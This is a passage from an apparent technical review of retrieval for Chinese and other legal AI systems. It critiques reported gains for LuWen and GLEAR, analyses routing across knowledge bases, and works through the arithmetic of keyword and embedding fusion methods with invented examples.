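2. It looks for paths through the graph that connect pairs of these questions, following the strongest link at each step. The two questions have no direct link, so any path between them has to pass through something else, such as the Civil Code article on repaying loans.
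3. It keeps the three best paths, writes out their contents as text and puts this in the prompt with the user's question.

The idea is that an article connecting several similar questions is probably relevant, even if its wording is nothing like the user's. The results for LuWen's model are below, alongside the average gains of the other models. Predicted prison terms are scored by how close they are to the correct term, as in LawBench. The other tasks are scored by F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that it gives. All scores run from 0 to 1.

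| Task | LuWen's model alone | With standard RAG | With GLEAR | Others' average gain: RAG | Others' average gain: GLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Prison term | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Points in dispute | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Applicable article | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Legal elements of the facts | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

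Averaged over the five tasks, standard RAG added about 2 points out of 100 to the score of LuWen's model, and GLEAR added about 7. The other models gained about 4 points with standard RAG and 8 with GLEAR, but the gains varied widely. Finding the applicable article is the task most like looking up the law. On that task, Lawyer-LLaMA, another Chinese legal model, rose from 21 points to 34 with standard RAG and to 47 with GLEAR. LuWen's model scored only 26 even with GLEAR.

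These gains come with several problems:

- **The averages in the text are too high.** Sun and colleagues report average gains of 13, 24, 14, 19 and 4 points for GLEAR on the five tasks. These match the largest gain on each task among the four general-purpose models they tested. The true average in their table, across all nine models and five tasks, is about 8 points, not the 14 in their abstract.
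- **The ablation has a suspicious row.** It removes parts of GLEAR while using ChatGLM3, a general Chinese model. The version without the graph is supposed to be standard RAG, but its five scores are identical to those of ChatGLM3 with no retrieval. The drop in that row probably measures the loss of all retrieval, and not just the graph.
- **The search material resembles the test.** The links between cases and articles come from the training part of CAIL2018, a large collection of Chinese criminal cases, and three of the five tasks use CAIL2018 as test data. The search may therefore find cases very like the one in the test, with the correct article attached.

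The starting scores also depend heavily on the set-up. LawBench drew on the same collections for two of these tasks and also scored them by F1. On LawBench, LuWen scored about 0.33 for the applicable article and 0.08 for the points in dispute, whereas Sun and colleagues found 0.19 and 0.27. Different prompts or samples evidently changed the scores far more than standard RAG did. This does not invalidate the comparison within either study, but it makes a gain of two points look unreliable.

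The experiment also left out LuWen's libraries, routing and keyword-first order. It shows that the model can benefit a little from retrieved text, but it didn't test whether LuWen's own search would find the right text. In another test, experts and a language model rated answers to 300 open-ended legal questions and preferred those written with GLEAR. That test did not include LuWen's model.

Other studies also found that the effect of retrieval depends on the task. *STARD* (2024) gave a Baichuan model ten retrieved articles, using two search methods. The model's accuracy on exam questions about legal knowledge rose from 26.6% to about 29%, but its accuracy at predicting criminal charges fell from 85.0% to 81.6% with one method and 76.6% with the other. The researchers suspect that Baichuan's training data already included the charge data. If so, the retrieved articles may have interfered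 with answers the model had already learned. The same could happen with LuWen, whose training included charge prediction.

*CitaLaw* (2024) tested LuWen's model only with retrieved law in the prompt, so its results can't show how much retrieval helped. On 500 questions from laypeople, the model averaged 48.99 across measures of style, correctness and citation. The general models Llama 3 and Qwen2 scored about 54 with the same kind of retrieval and about 43 without it. About half of that gain came from the style measure. On 500 questions from legal practitioners, retrieval raised Llama 3's average by 3 points and lowered Qwen2's by 1.4.

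### The missing ablation

An experiment to settle the matter would keep LuWen's language model, prompt and questions fixed and change one part of the search at a time:

| Run | Change | What the comparison with full LuWen measures |
|---|---|---|
| No search | The model answers from memory | Retrieval as a whole |
| No routing | Search all six libraries every time | Choosing libraries first |
| Merged ranking | Rank keyword and embedding results together | Keyword-first ordering |
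| No threshold | Keep embedding results whatever their similarity | The threshold |
| Perfect search | A lawyer selects the texts | The room left for a better search |

Testing the fine-tuned Baichuan with and without LuWen's search would also help separate the effects of training and retrieval. If the search alone raised Baichuan's score from 44 to nearly 84, retrieval could produce most of the gain without the extra pre-training. If LuWen still scored near 84 with its search off, the gain would be due to training. Both results are possible, because retrieval may supply the same articles that a better-trained model has learned.

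Fifty questions would be too few, because a five-point gain in accuracy would amount to only two or three answers, which could easily be luck. With 500 questions, the same gain might mean that the search corrected 50 answers and spoiled 25, and chance would rarely produce a split that uneven.

The test questions should be absent from both the training data and the exam library. Half could describe a problem in everyday words and half could cite a legal article by number, to test the keyword steps on both kinds of question. Lawyers who do not know which run produced an answer should record whether it is correct and count its fabricated citations and unsupported claims. Measuring recall at k separately would show whether each change to the search affected the texts found or only the answer.

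Outsiders could run much of this with the project's public files, but only LuWen's developers can test the settings they actually used.

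## Does choosing a knowledge base before searching improve accuracy?

Choosing a knowledge base before searching can improve accuracy if the system rarely chooses the wrong one. Nobody seems to have measured this for a set of legal libraries like LuWen's. The closest test, on French historical archives, combined routing with a reserved share of results for each collection, and together they raised answer accuracy from 31% to 48%. Most of the legal studies changed several parts of a system at once, so it is unclear how much of their gains came from routing.

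Routing prevents texts in other knowledge bases from displacing the right text in the prompt, which has room for only a few texts. But if the router picks the wrong knowledge base, the system can't find the right text, however good its search is.

### The break-even point

Suppose that each question has one relevant text and that the router picks one library. Let $r$ be the probability that it picks the right one, $g$ the recall when the system searches only that library, and $u$ the recall when it searches everything. With routing, the system finds the text only if the router is right and the search then succeeds. Routing therefore improves recall only if

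$$r \times g > u.$$

With 1,000 questions and the invented values $r = 0.90$, $g = 0.85$ and $u = 0.78$, searching everything finds the text for 780 questions. Routing sends 900 questions to the right library, and the search succeeds for 85% of them, or 765. Routing does slightly worse, even though each search is easier. To break even, the router would have to be right about 92% of the time ($0.78 / 0.85$).

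Even a perfect router would add only seven points here, the difference between $g$ and $u$. If the libraries were so different that a combined search rarely returned texts from the wrong one, $g$ might be only 0.80, and the break-even point would rise to 97.5%. Routing helps most when the other libraries contain many texts that look relevant but are wrong for the question.

The formula assumes that search works equally well on the questions the router gets right and wrong, but questions the router gets wrong may also be hard to search for. Suppose a search of the right library would succeed for only 50 of the 100 misrouted questions. To keep the average at 85%, it must succeed for 800 of the other 900, and routing now succeeds on 20 more questions than searching without it. A fair test should therefore measure recall with and without routing instead of multiplying two averages.

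A system can also route only the questions on which its router has high confidence and search everything for the rest. Suppose the router has high confidence on 600 of the 1,000 questions, and is right on 98% of those and 78% of the other 400, an average of 90%. The system then finds the text for about 812 questions, more than with either method alone. This requires a router whose confidence is lower when it is more likely to be wrong. LuWen's keyword matching, as described, gives no measure of confidence.

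### Questions that need a statute and a case

A dismissed worker may need both the article on unfair dismissal and a case that shows how courts apply it. These are in different knowledge bases, so if the router can choose only one, the search will miss the article or the case. LuWen's router can choose several, but it has to include both of the right ones.

Suppose all the chances are independent. If the system includes each needed library with a probability of 0.90 and then finds the right text in it with a probability of 0.85, it finds both texts $(0.90 \times 0.85)^2$ of the time, or about 59%. Searching everything finds both $0.78^2$ of the time, or about 61%. However, the chances are unlikely to be independent when all the libraries share one ranking, because a huge case library may fill every place and crowd out the statute. The system can prevent this by reserving places for each library.

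Pellet, Perez and Puren (2026), in *ORDER*, tested both routing and reserved places. Their sources are transcripts of French parliamentary debates and two newspapers, all from 1887. Each of their 875 questions needs two documents from different collections. The debates are more than thirty times as large as the newspapers combined. When they searched all the sources by embedding, the debates supplied 81% of the top three results even for questions that only the newspapers could answer.

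Their router is a logistic regression, a simple classifier that learns a weight for each number in the question's embedding. It correctly predicted which two collections a question needed for 80% of the 438 test questions. Most of its errors confused the two newspapers. If the system had searched only the two predicted collections, 84 of the 287 questions that needed the debates would have lost one of their two sources.

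Pellet and colleagues therefore simplified the router's task. The system always searches both newspapers, and the router decides only whether to add the debates. It was right 98.9% of the time. It left out the debates for two of the 287 questions that needed them and added them unnecessarily for three of the 151 newspaper questions. The second error is milder because the system still searches the right sources.

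The experiment compared searching everything, routing alone, reserved places alone, and routing and reserved places together. The combination raised recall at 3 from 37.7% to 53.7% and answer accuracy, as graded by a language model, from 31.0% to 48.1%. With BM25 instead of embeddings, recall at 5 rose from 30.7% to 57.0%. The design can isolate the effect of routing, but these gains come from the combination, and reserved places may account for much of them.

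The result may not carry over to law. Questions about parliamentary debates are probably easy to recognise, but LuWen's statutes, textbooks and exam questions cover the same subjects, so a question's topic may not show which of them to search. Every question in the French test also came from a known pair of collections, while a question from the public may need only one library or as many as four.

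### Word lists, classifiers and language models

Routing with a keyword list takes the least computation, and developers can see exactly why a question was sent to a particular knowledge base. It works less well when a question is worded unexpectedly, as in the LuWen example of the worker who hasn't been given "a penny".

A trained classifier should work better, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts its decision time at under ten milliseconds, but somebody has to label its training examples first. A large language model can choose among the libraries using a description of each. This needs no labelled examples and should handle ordinary speech better, but it adds the cost and delay of another model call.

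*HyPA-RAG* (Kalra, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared several classifiers on a related task, sorting questions by whether they needed one, two, or at least three passages from a law.

| Classifier | F1 |
|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.34 |
| BART, without training examples | 0.29 |
| DeBERTa, without training examples | 0.38 |
| Logistic regression on the question's words | 0.84 |
| Support vector machine on the question's words | 0.86 |
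| DistilBERT, trained on the examples | 0.90 |

The two classifiers that used only words scored close to the best one. Unlike a keyword list, they learned from examples how much weight to give each word. BART and DeBERTa were given only short labels such as "simple question", and both are small, old models, so their poor scores are weak evidence of how a current large language model would perform. The test may also have been too easy, because GPT-4o wrote the questions and each type probably had a recognisable style. The researchers lengthened, shortened and misspelled some of the questions to reduce this problem.

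There is little direct evidence on how well large language models work as routers. *Compliance Brain Assistant* (2025) describes a system for company compliance staff in which a language model chose between a quick and a thorough way of handling each query. In a test of only 15 queries, it chose correctly for 13 (86.7%).

*Navigating Global AI Regulation* (2026) describes a system that combines two methods. It first looks for the names of 68 jurisdictions and other entities in the question. It uses a language model only when the wording is less direct, as in "Chinese regulations", and the model can return only entities that the collection covers. For questions that compare jurisdictions, the system turns off the entity filter so that it does not exclude one side of the comparison.

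### Narrowing criminal law by topic

The legal system that comes closest to LuWen's approach is SaRAF, by Li, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Generative Legal Question Answering Based on Statutory Articles Retrieval*. Its data are about 10,000 questions on Chinese criminal law from online advice sites. SaRAF works in four steps:

1. A language model, trained on labelled questions, decides which of three broad classes apply: specific crimes, general rules, and related laws outside criminal law.
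2. Another model predicts the topics within each class, such as robbery or theft.
3. A third model reads each article filed under those topics and outputs 1 if it would help to answer the question and 0 if not. If no article gets a 1, the system takes the closest one by embedding.
4. A final model writes the answer from the question and the chosen articles.

Choosing the topic in two stages was more accurate than choosing it in one. With ChatGLM3-6B, a Chinese model with about six billion parameters, F1 for topics rose from 77.2 to 91.6 out of 100. The five other models gained between 0.3 and 6.2 points. SaRAF with ChatGLM3-6B then found 81% of the relevant articles, and 56% of the articles it returned were relevant. But the test questions for this step came with the topics predicted in the previous step, so an article excluded because of a wrong topic may not have counted as a miss.

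The answers also improved. For ChatGLM3-6B, the wording score ROUGE-L was 40.9 with SaRAF and 29.7 with standard RAG. The gap was much smaller for Qwen-7B, which scored 42.0 with SaRAF and 39.3 with standard RAG. People also checked ChatGLM3-6B's answers to 100 questions. Standard RAG produced more wrong, irrelevant and legally contradictory answers than the model did with no articles. SaRAF produced fewer than either, though 20% of its answers were still wrong.

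These results suggest that poor retrieval can be worse than none, but they don't show that the topic step caused the improvement. The standard RAG system ranked fragments of the library by embedding, while SaRAF used a model trained to judge each article. Separating the effect of the topic step from that of the trained model would require a test in which the same model judged articles from the whole library. Li, Di and colleagues give an example of a question for which an embedding search of the whole library returned many irrelevant articles, but one example isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

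Another example from the same paper shows the risk of narrowing the search. A user asks about a fraud involving 500 yuan, a sum so small that the answer depends on an administrative law on minor offences. Without the right articles, one model gave the criminal penalty for fraud without taking the sum into account. Another model's answer recognised that there was a minimum sum but didn't establish whether 500 yuan reached it.

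### Routing by difficulty

Researchers also use "routing" to mean choosing whether to search at all, how much to search and which model to run, as in the survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026). A mistake in these choices may return too few texts or waste time, but it doesn't exclude a whole knowledge base.

HyPA-RAG searches a single 15-page text, New York City's law on automated hiring tools and its enforcement rules, so it has no knowledge bases to choose between. Its routing classifier instead sets how many passages to retrieve and how many times to reword the question. For a question that needs one passage, the system retrieves five and writes three rewordings. For a question that needs two, it retrieves ten and writes five rewordings.

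With these adaptive settings, 81.4% of answers scored at least four out of five for correctness, compared with 76.6% for the best fixed number of passages. Part of the gain may come from the rewordings, which the fixed runs do not appear to have used. Kalra and colleagues therefore tested several changes together, and a system that reworded every question the same number of times might have done as well.

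*CoAL-RAG* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) chooses among four search methods for questions about Chinese law. It gives each question a difficulty score from 0 to 1. Half of the score reflects the question, including how many sub-questions and conditions it contains and how many areas of law it touches. The other half reflects the search results, and is higher if BM25 finds no strong match and returns different texts from the embedding search.

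The system uses embedding search for the easiest questions and combines keyword and embedding search for the next group. For harder questions, it uses a graph of linked legal provisions, and for the hardest, it also checks the graph's results against the retrieved text. For example, a question about resigning during a probation period scored 0.31, so the system used the combined search. A question about who owns a patent on software written after hours on company equipment scored 0.79, above the 0.70 threshold for adding the check against the text.

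In an ablation, Su and colleagues removed each half of the score in turn. F1 for finding the right articles was 0.531 with the full score, 0.498 without the question's own features and 0.516 without the comparison of search results. This suggests that both signals help the router choose, but it doesn't show that choosing beats using one good method for every question. Comparisons with other systems don't show this either, because those systems also differ in their graphs, ranking and filtering.

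Choosing a search method may improve accuracy only slightly on some legal collections. On the legal questions in *RAGRouter-Bench* (2026), a test of this kind of routing, DeepSeek-V3 answered 31.6% correctly when the method was picked at random and 32.2% when it always used the method that was most often best across the test.

A question's difficulty also has little to do with where its answer is. In CoAL-RAG, a question about eligibility for government housing benefits scored only 0.26 for difficulty, but the system failed on it because its library had no local policies.

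### Searching every library

LawCompass (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has an "intent router", which makes a simpler decision than LuWen's similarly named "intent recognition". Fixed text patterns first catch greetings, questions about the system and very broad legal keywords. A language model then sorts everything else into small talk, legal questions that need clarifying, questions about the assistant, and legal queries. Only legal queries go on to the search, which covers both statutes and cases.

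If this router mistakes a legal query for small talk, the system retrieves no law. But the router can't send a question about wages to the wrong knowledge base. The system has 220,000 statutory provisions and 100,000 cases, and it arranges the results by legal authority after the search.

Cheng and colleagues did not publish a test of the router. They tested whether it helps to search with both the user's question and a version rewritten in legal terms. Across 20 queries, the share of relevant texts among the top five was 76% with the original question, 75% with the rewritten one and 79% with both. In its mode for longer research reports, LawCompass lets a language model choose sources through a planning step that assigns each subtask to legal sources, the web or both, but that choice is also untested.

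Another system, JurisMMA, predicts the outcomes of Chinese criminal cases without routing (Kang, Gong and colleagues, *Multimodal Multi-Agent Empowered Legal Judgment Prediction*, 2026). For every case, it searches 438 articles of criminal law, 483 charges and 46,365 precedents. It takes the ten closest articles and the ten closest charges, and searches the precedents separately, so the precedents can't crowd out the articles even though there are about a hundred times as many.

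This makes sense for a system that always does the same job, because every criminal judgment needs a law article and a charge. It would be wasteful for LuWen, where a user who asks for a contract template rarely needs an exam question.

With GPT-4o as the language model, removing the libraries lowered JurisMMA's accuracy on the applicable article from 87.2% to 65.3%, and on the charge from 88.2% to 80.1%. Kang and colleagues removed all three libraries at once, so the result supports retrieval in general but does not show whether choosing one library for each case would raise or lower accuracy.

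### The right library but the wrong document

Even after a router picks the right knowledge base, the search may face thousands of similar documents and return text from the wrong one. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025) measured this error in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* by searching 362 non-disclosure agreements, which are contracts to keep information secret. Each question concerned one named agreement, but more than 95% of the retrieved passages came from others.

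One question was whether an agreement with the company Evelozcity let the other side develop similar information independently. The search returned the heading of another company's agreement. The clauses in such contracts are nearly identical, and a passage from the middle often doesn't name the parties.

The 95% figure is a share of all the passages retrieved, so it depends partly on how many passages the system retrieves. If a contract has only 20 passages and the system retrieves 50, at least 30 must come from other documents. Still, putting many such passages into the prompt increases the risk that the model will quote the wrong contract.

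In one study, a language model summarised each document in about 150 characters, and the researchers added the summary to every passage from that document before computing the passage's embedding. This roughly halved how often the search retrieved passages from the wrong document across four collections of contracts and privacy policies. Summaries designed with legal experts, which listed more distinguishing details, worked no better than general ones. Adding BM25 keyword search also reduced these errors, but made the retrieved passages less precise and less complete.

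Routing like LuWen's would not have helped here, since all 362 agreements would be in the same library. Filtering by company name might have solved most of the problem. Reuter and colleagues did not test whether better passages led to better answers, nor did they test statutes or court cases. But statutes from different regions can be just as similar, as can successive versions of one article, and the useful labels for these are place and date.

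### Routing by jurisdiction and date

The German exam test *GPBam* (2026) shows that a search can still miss most of the relevant articles after a missing jurisdiction is added to its library. The test's questions cover public law, which in Germany is partly federal and partly state law. With only federal law in the library, recall at 10 for state law was necessarily zero. When the researchers added 7,008 articles of Bavarian law and changed nothing else, recall for state law rose to only 4.3%, and overall recall rose from 2.3% to 3.5%.

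*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) warns that searching entire state codes can introduce reasoning errors in surveys of US state law, which is a reason to narrow the search. It also notes that many states put the relevant rules in regulations or official guidance, which a search limited to statutes will miss. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) points out that a system may need to collect many documents before it can decide which jurisdiction applies, in which case it can't choose a knowledge base by jurisdiction before searching.

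The clearest legal evidence for narrowing a search comes from questions whose answers depend on which version of a law was in force on a given date. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested 312 such questions on German statutes. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful at the time, but an amendment in August 2017 made such orders lawful.

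The system uses a fixed text pattern to extract the date from the question and a language model to identify the statute. It then searches only the versions in force on that date. The next table covers 113 questions that require an older version of a single provision. It shows the share of answers whose legal conclusion got full marks from a language model acting as judge.

| Model | No search | Web search | Date filter and embedding search |
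|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 49.6% | 46.9% | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.4% | 63.7% | 78.8% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 37.2% | 39.8% | 50.4% |

Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a model can guess the right conclusion more easily than it can earn marks for legal reasoning. The share of Claude Opus 4.5's answers with full marks for reasoning rose from 3.5% without search to 53.1% with the date filter. The model's score without search partly reflects caution, because it was instructed to refuse when it lacked information and refused to answer 25 of the questions.

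The table compares whole systems, but Prior and colleagues also tested some of the questions with only the date filter removed. They report a "substantial drop in accuracy" but give no figure, so the result supports filtering by date without showing how much the filter contributed. They did not separately test having the language model pick a statute, a step closer to choosing a library than date filtering is.

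Their questions also suited the filter because each one includes the date of the events. A client may instead say "last spring" or mention several dates. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that the version of a law that applies generally depends on when the legally relevant events occurred. Suppose a Chinese buyer signed a contract in 2019, the seller broke it in 2020 and the buyer sued in 2022. A filter that picks 2022 would search the Civil Code and exclude the old Contract Law, which may well govern the dispute.

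## In what ways can keyword and embedding results be combined?

A system that searches by both keyword and embedding gets two ranked lists and must combine them. It can put every keyword result first, add the two scores, or add values based only on rank. A fourth method mixes keywords into the question's embedding before the search, so the search produces only one list. The Chinese legal model ChatLaw used this method in 2023.

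### Two scores for five articles

Suppose a worker asks, "My boss dismissed me for no reason. Do I get compensation?" An invented collection holds 1,000 short articles of law, and the system has to rank these five:

| Article | Text |
|---|---|
| 18 | An employee may resign without giving a reason by thirty days' written notice. |
| 20 | An employer shall give the employee written notice of dismissal and state the reason. |
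| 23 | An employer that unlawfully terminates an employment contract shall reinstate the employee or pay compensation. |
| 40 | Compensation for an injury at work includes compensation for lost wages. |
| 61 | The tribunal may dismiss a claim for compensation and shall state the reason for the dismissal. |

The worker most needs Article 23. Article 20 helps a little because it requires the employer to give a reason. Article 61 doesn't help, because "dismiss" there refers to a tribunal rejecting a claim.

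The BM25 formula for keyword search has several versions. *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge* (2025) uses this one:

$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{IDF}(w_i)\,\frac{f(w_i,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(w_i,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\mathrm{avgdl}}\right)}$$

$$\mathrm{IDF}(w_i)=\ln\left(\frac{N-n(w_i)+0.5}{n(w_i)+0.5}+1\right)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $q$ is the question, $w_1$ to $w_m$ are its words, and $d$ is the text to score.
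- $f(w_i,d)$ is the number of times the word $w_i$ occurs in the text.
- $|d|$ is the length of the text in words, and $\mathrm{avgdl}$ is the average length in the collection.
- $N$ is the number of texts in the collection, and $n(w_i)$ is the number that contain $w_i$.
- $k_1$, typically 1.5, controls how much repeated words add.
- $b$, typically 0.75, controls how much the length of the text matters.

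Inverse document frequency (IDF) gives rare words more weight. If 20 of the 1,000 articles contain a form of "dismiss", 60 contain "compensation" and 100 contain "reason", their IDFs are about 3.9, 2.8 and 2.3. The 1 inside the logarithm keeps the weight positive. Without it, a word found in more than half of the texts would lower the score of every text that contained it.

The fraction in the first formula limits the effect of repetition. In a text of average length, one occurrence of a word multiplies its IDF by 1, two by 1.43, and ten by 2.17. The multiplier stays below 2.5 however often the word occurs. A word also counts for less in a long text, because a long text has more room for chance matches.

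Suppose the average article has 16 words, the same as Article 61, and the system treats "dismiss", "dismissed" and "dismissal" as one word. Article 61 contains that word twice, which adds 1.43 × 3.9, or about 5.6, to its score. Adding 2.8 for "compensation" and 2.3 for "reason" brings the article's total to 10.7. Article 23 shares only "compensation" with the question, so it scores 2.9.

Embedding search uses cosine similarity instead. For two embeddings $u$ and $v$, each a list of $n$ numbers, the formula is

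$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i^2}},$$

where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the $i$-th numbers in each list. The top multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom is the length of one arrow times the length of the other, so only their directions matter. For the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24, the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, and the similarity is 0.96. Doubling every number in one of them would change nothing. Real embeddings are much longer than two numbers, and similarities can range from −1 to 1.

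The next table shows both scores for the five articles and each article's rank under the first three ways of combining the scores. The similarities are invented.

| Article | BM25 | Cosine similarity | Keyword first | Weighted sum | Rank fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61, rejected claims | 10.7 | 0.42 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 20, notice of dismissal | 6.6 | 0.58 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 40, work injuries | 4.5 | 0.50 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
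| 23, unlawful termination | 2.9 | 0.82 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 18, resignation | 2.5 | 0.55 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each method ranks a different article first. Slightly different scores would have produced a different winner, so this result doesn't show that the weighted sum is the best method.

### Keyword results always first

The simplest method, which Wu and colleagues chose for LuWen, lists the keyword results in order and then adds any others that the embedding search found. All five articles share at least one word with the question, so the keyword search returns all of them and the embedding similarities don't affect the order. The useless Article 61 comes first and Article 23 comes fourth.

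This is like adding the scores after giving every keyword match a bonus too large for any similarity score to offset. Limiting the number of keyword results would make the rule less strict. If the system kept only the best two, the list would start with Articles 61 and 20, followed by Articles 23, 18 and 40 from the embedding search, which would move Article 23 up to third.

### A weighted sum of scores

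A system can also add the scores, giving each search a weight. Bruch, Gai and Ingber (2022), in *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval*, write the sum as

$$F(q,d)=\alpha\, E(q,d)+(1-\alpha)\,K(q,d),$$

where $E$ is the embedding score, $K$ is the keyword score and $\alpha$ is a number from 0 to 1. At $\alpha = 1$ only the embedding search counts, and at $\alpha = 0$ only the keyword search does. GLEAR, the search method that researchers tried with LuWen's model, also adds a BM25 score to a similarity.

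The raw scores are on such different scales that combining them directly works poorly. With equal weights, Article 61 would get half of 10.7 plus half of 0.42, or 5.56, and Article 23 would get 1.86. The similarities differ by at most 0.40, while the BM25 scores differ by more than 8, so the keyword search would determine the order almost by itself. BM25 scores also tend to rise with the number of words in the question, so a weight that suited short questions would be wrong for long ones.

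The usual solution is min-max scaling, which puts both sets of scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{scaled score}=\frac{s-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}.$$

Here $s$ is a text's score, and $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores among the results for that question. Article 23 has the highest similarity, so its embedding score becomes 1. Its keyword score becomes (2.9 − 2.5) / (10.7 − 2.5), or 0.05. With equal weights, its total is 0.52. Article 61 has the highest keyword score and the lowest similarity, so its scores become 1 and 0, and its total is 0.50. Article 20 gets 0.45.

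The lead is narrow, and Article 61 would come first if $\alpha$ were below about 0.49. At $\alpha = 0.8$, Article 23 would rank first by a wide margin and Article 61 would drop to last.

Min-max scaling also hides poor results. If the best similarity for a question were 0.34 and the worst 0.30, the best would still become 1, although nothing in the collection was close to the question. Adding one result with a very low score can change the scaled scores of the others.

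A variant replaces the lowest score found with the lowest score possible, which is 0 for BM25 and −1 for cosine similarity. Bruch and colleagues found that the best weight changed less from one collection to another with this variant. But a weight that suits one kind of scaling may not suit another. With this variant and $\alpha = 0.5$, Article 61 comes first again, because all five scaled similarities fall between 0.78 and 1 and so have little effect on the order. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.78 restores the order in the table.

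That is an instance of a general result proved by Bruch and colleagues. For any single question, changing the weight can exactly compensate for switching between min-max scaling and z-scores (distances from the average, measured in standard deviations). The new weight may differ from question to question, though, and a working system normally uses one weight for all of them. In their experiments, a single new weight nearly reproduced the old order for most questions. They conclude that the choice of scaling matters little as long as the weight is adjusted to suit it.

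Choosing the weight takes some questions with known relevant texts, though Bruch and colleagues needed only a small set. They chose $\alpha = 0.8$ for three general collections that resembled their embedding model's training data. None of their nine collections was legal, so a legal system would need its own labelled questions.

### Reciprocal rank fusion

Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem of scale by throwing the scores away. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, give each text the score

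$$\mathrm{RRF}(d)=\sum_{r\in R}\frac{1}{k+r(d)},$$

where $R$ is the set of rankings, $r(d)$ is the place of text $d$ in one of them, and $k$ is a constant, which they set to 60. Article 61 is first by keyword and fifth by embedding:

$$\frac{1}{60+1}+\frac{1}{60+5}=0.0318.$$

Article 20 is second in both lists:

$$\frac{1}{60+2}+\frac{1}{60+2}=0.0323.$$

Article 20 therefore beats Article 61. It also beats Article 23, which is first by embedding but fourth by keyword and scores 0.0320.

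The constant $k$ controls how much more a first place counts than a lower one. If $k$ were 0, a first place would count twice as much as a second, and Article 61 would score 1.2 to Article 20's 1.0. The two articles tie at $k = 1$, and Article 20 scores higher at any larger value. At $k = 60$, a first place counts only 1.6% more than a second, so with a list this short, the method is almost the same as adding each article's two places and ranking the lowest total first.

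Cormack and colleagues used the constant $k$ to limit the damage when one search wrongly puts a text at the top. They chose $k = 60$ in a pilot experiment that merged the results of 30 versions of one search engine. They measured the merged results by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant texts are nearer the top. The score was 0.2072 at $k = 0$, 0.2145 at 60, 0.2147 at 80 and 0.2098 at 500, so they called the choice "not critical".

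Merging two lists is a different task from merging 30. Bruch and colleagues also disagree about the constant. They gave the keyword and embedding searches separate constants and found that the results were sensitive to both. Constants tuned on one collection worked poorly on others.

The two papers also disagree about discarding the scores. Cormack and colleagues see this as an advantage, because scores from different search methods are arbitrary and hard to compare. Bruch and colleagues object that it wastes information. In the example, Article 23 leads Article 20 by 0.24 in similarity and Article 20 leads Article 18 by only 0.03, but rank fusion treats both gaps as a difference of one place.

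Texts that appear in only one list cause a problem. The original formula assumes that every ranking covers every text, but real systems keep only the top results from each search. If a missing text gets no score from that list, a text that ranks first by embedding but is absent from the keyword list scores 1/61, or 0.0164. A text that ranks fiftieth in both lists scores 0.0182 and is placed above it, as is any other text in the top 61 of both lists.

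This could be a problem in law, where an article may answer a layperson's question without sharing a word with it. Bruch and colleagues avoid the problem by computing the missing score before they merge the lists, which takes a little extra computation for each question.

Rank fusion is easy to add to a legal system because it needs no labelled questions. In *Long-Context Long-Form Question Answering for Legal Domain*, Kulkarni, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026) use it at JPMorgan Chase to search long legal and tax documents. Their system merges BM25 results with those of a 3,072-dimensional OpenAI embedding model, and they give 60 as the typical value of the constant in the fusion formula.

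### ChatLaw's blended embeddings

The first three methods all keep a keyword search, in which a text scores for containing the user's words. Cui, Ning and colleagues (2023), in *Chatlaw*, tried ordinary searches with MySQL, a database program, and Elasticsearch, a search engine, but found the results "unsatisfactory". In the June 2023 version of their paper, the system instead uses a language model to extract keywords from the question, then turns those keywords into embeddings.

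An invented example shows how their Algorithm 1 works. A tenant writes, "My landlord has sold the flat and the new owner wants me out by Friday. What about my deposit?" Most of the message is about having to leave, so its embedding may lie closer to the law on eviction than to the law on deposits. Each embedding in this example has only two numbers, which stand roughly for "leaving a home" and "money held by a landlord".

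1. **Load the models.** One extracts keywords. The other, BERT, is an older language model from Google that turns text into embeddings.
2. **Load the legal database.** It has three provisions here: notice before eviction (1, 0), refund of a deposit when a lease ends early (0.6, 0.8), and the maximum deposit (0, 1).
3. **Set every provision's score to 0.**
4. **Extract the keywords and compute the embeddings.** The keywords are "eviction" (1, 0) and "deposit" (0, 1). The whole question becomes (0.96, 0.28).
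5. **Set the weight of the question, $\alpha$.** Cui and colleagues give no value, so this example uses 0.5.
6. **Blend each keyword with the question.** For keyword embedding $k_i$ and question embedding $s$, the blend is

$$v_i=\frac{k_i}{\lVert k_i\rVert}+\alpha\,\frac{s}{\lVert s\rVert}.$$

The double bars mean an arrow's length, so the division scales every arrow to length 1 before the weight applies. The "eviction" blend is (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.96, 0.28) = (1.48, 0.14). The "deposit" blend is (0.48, 1.14).

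7. **Compare each blend with every provision.** The system adds each cosine similarity to that provision's score.
8. **Return the provisions with the highest scores.**

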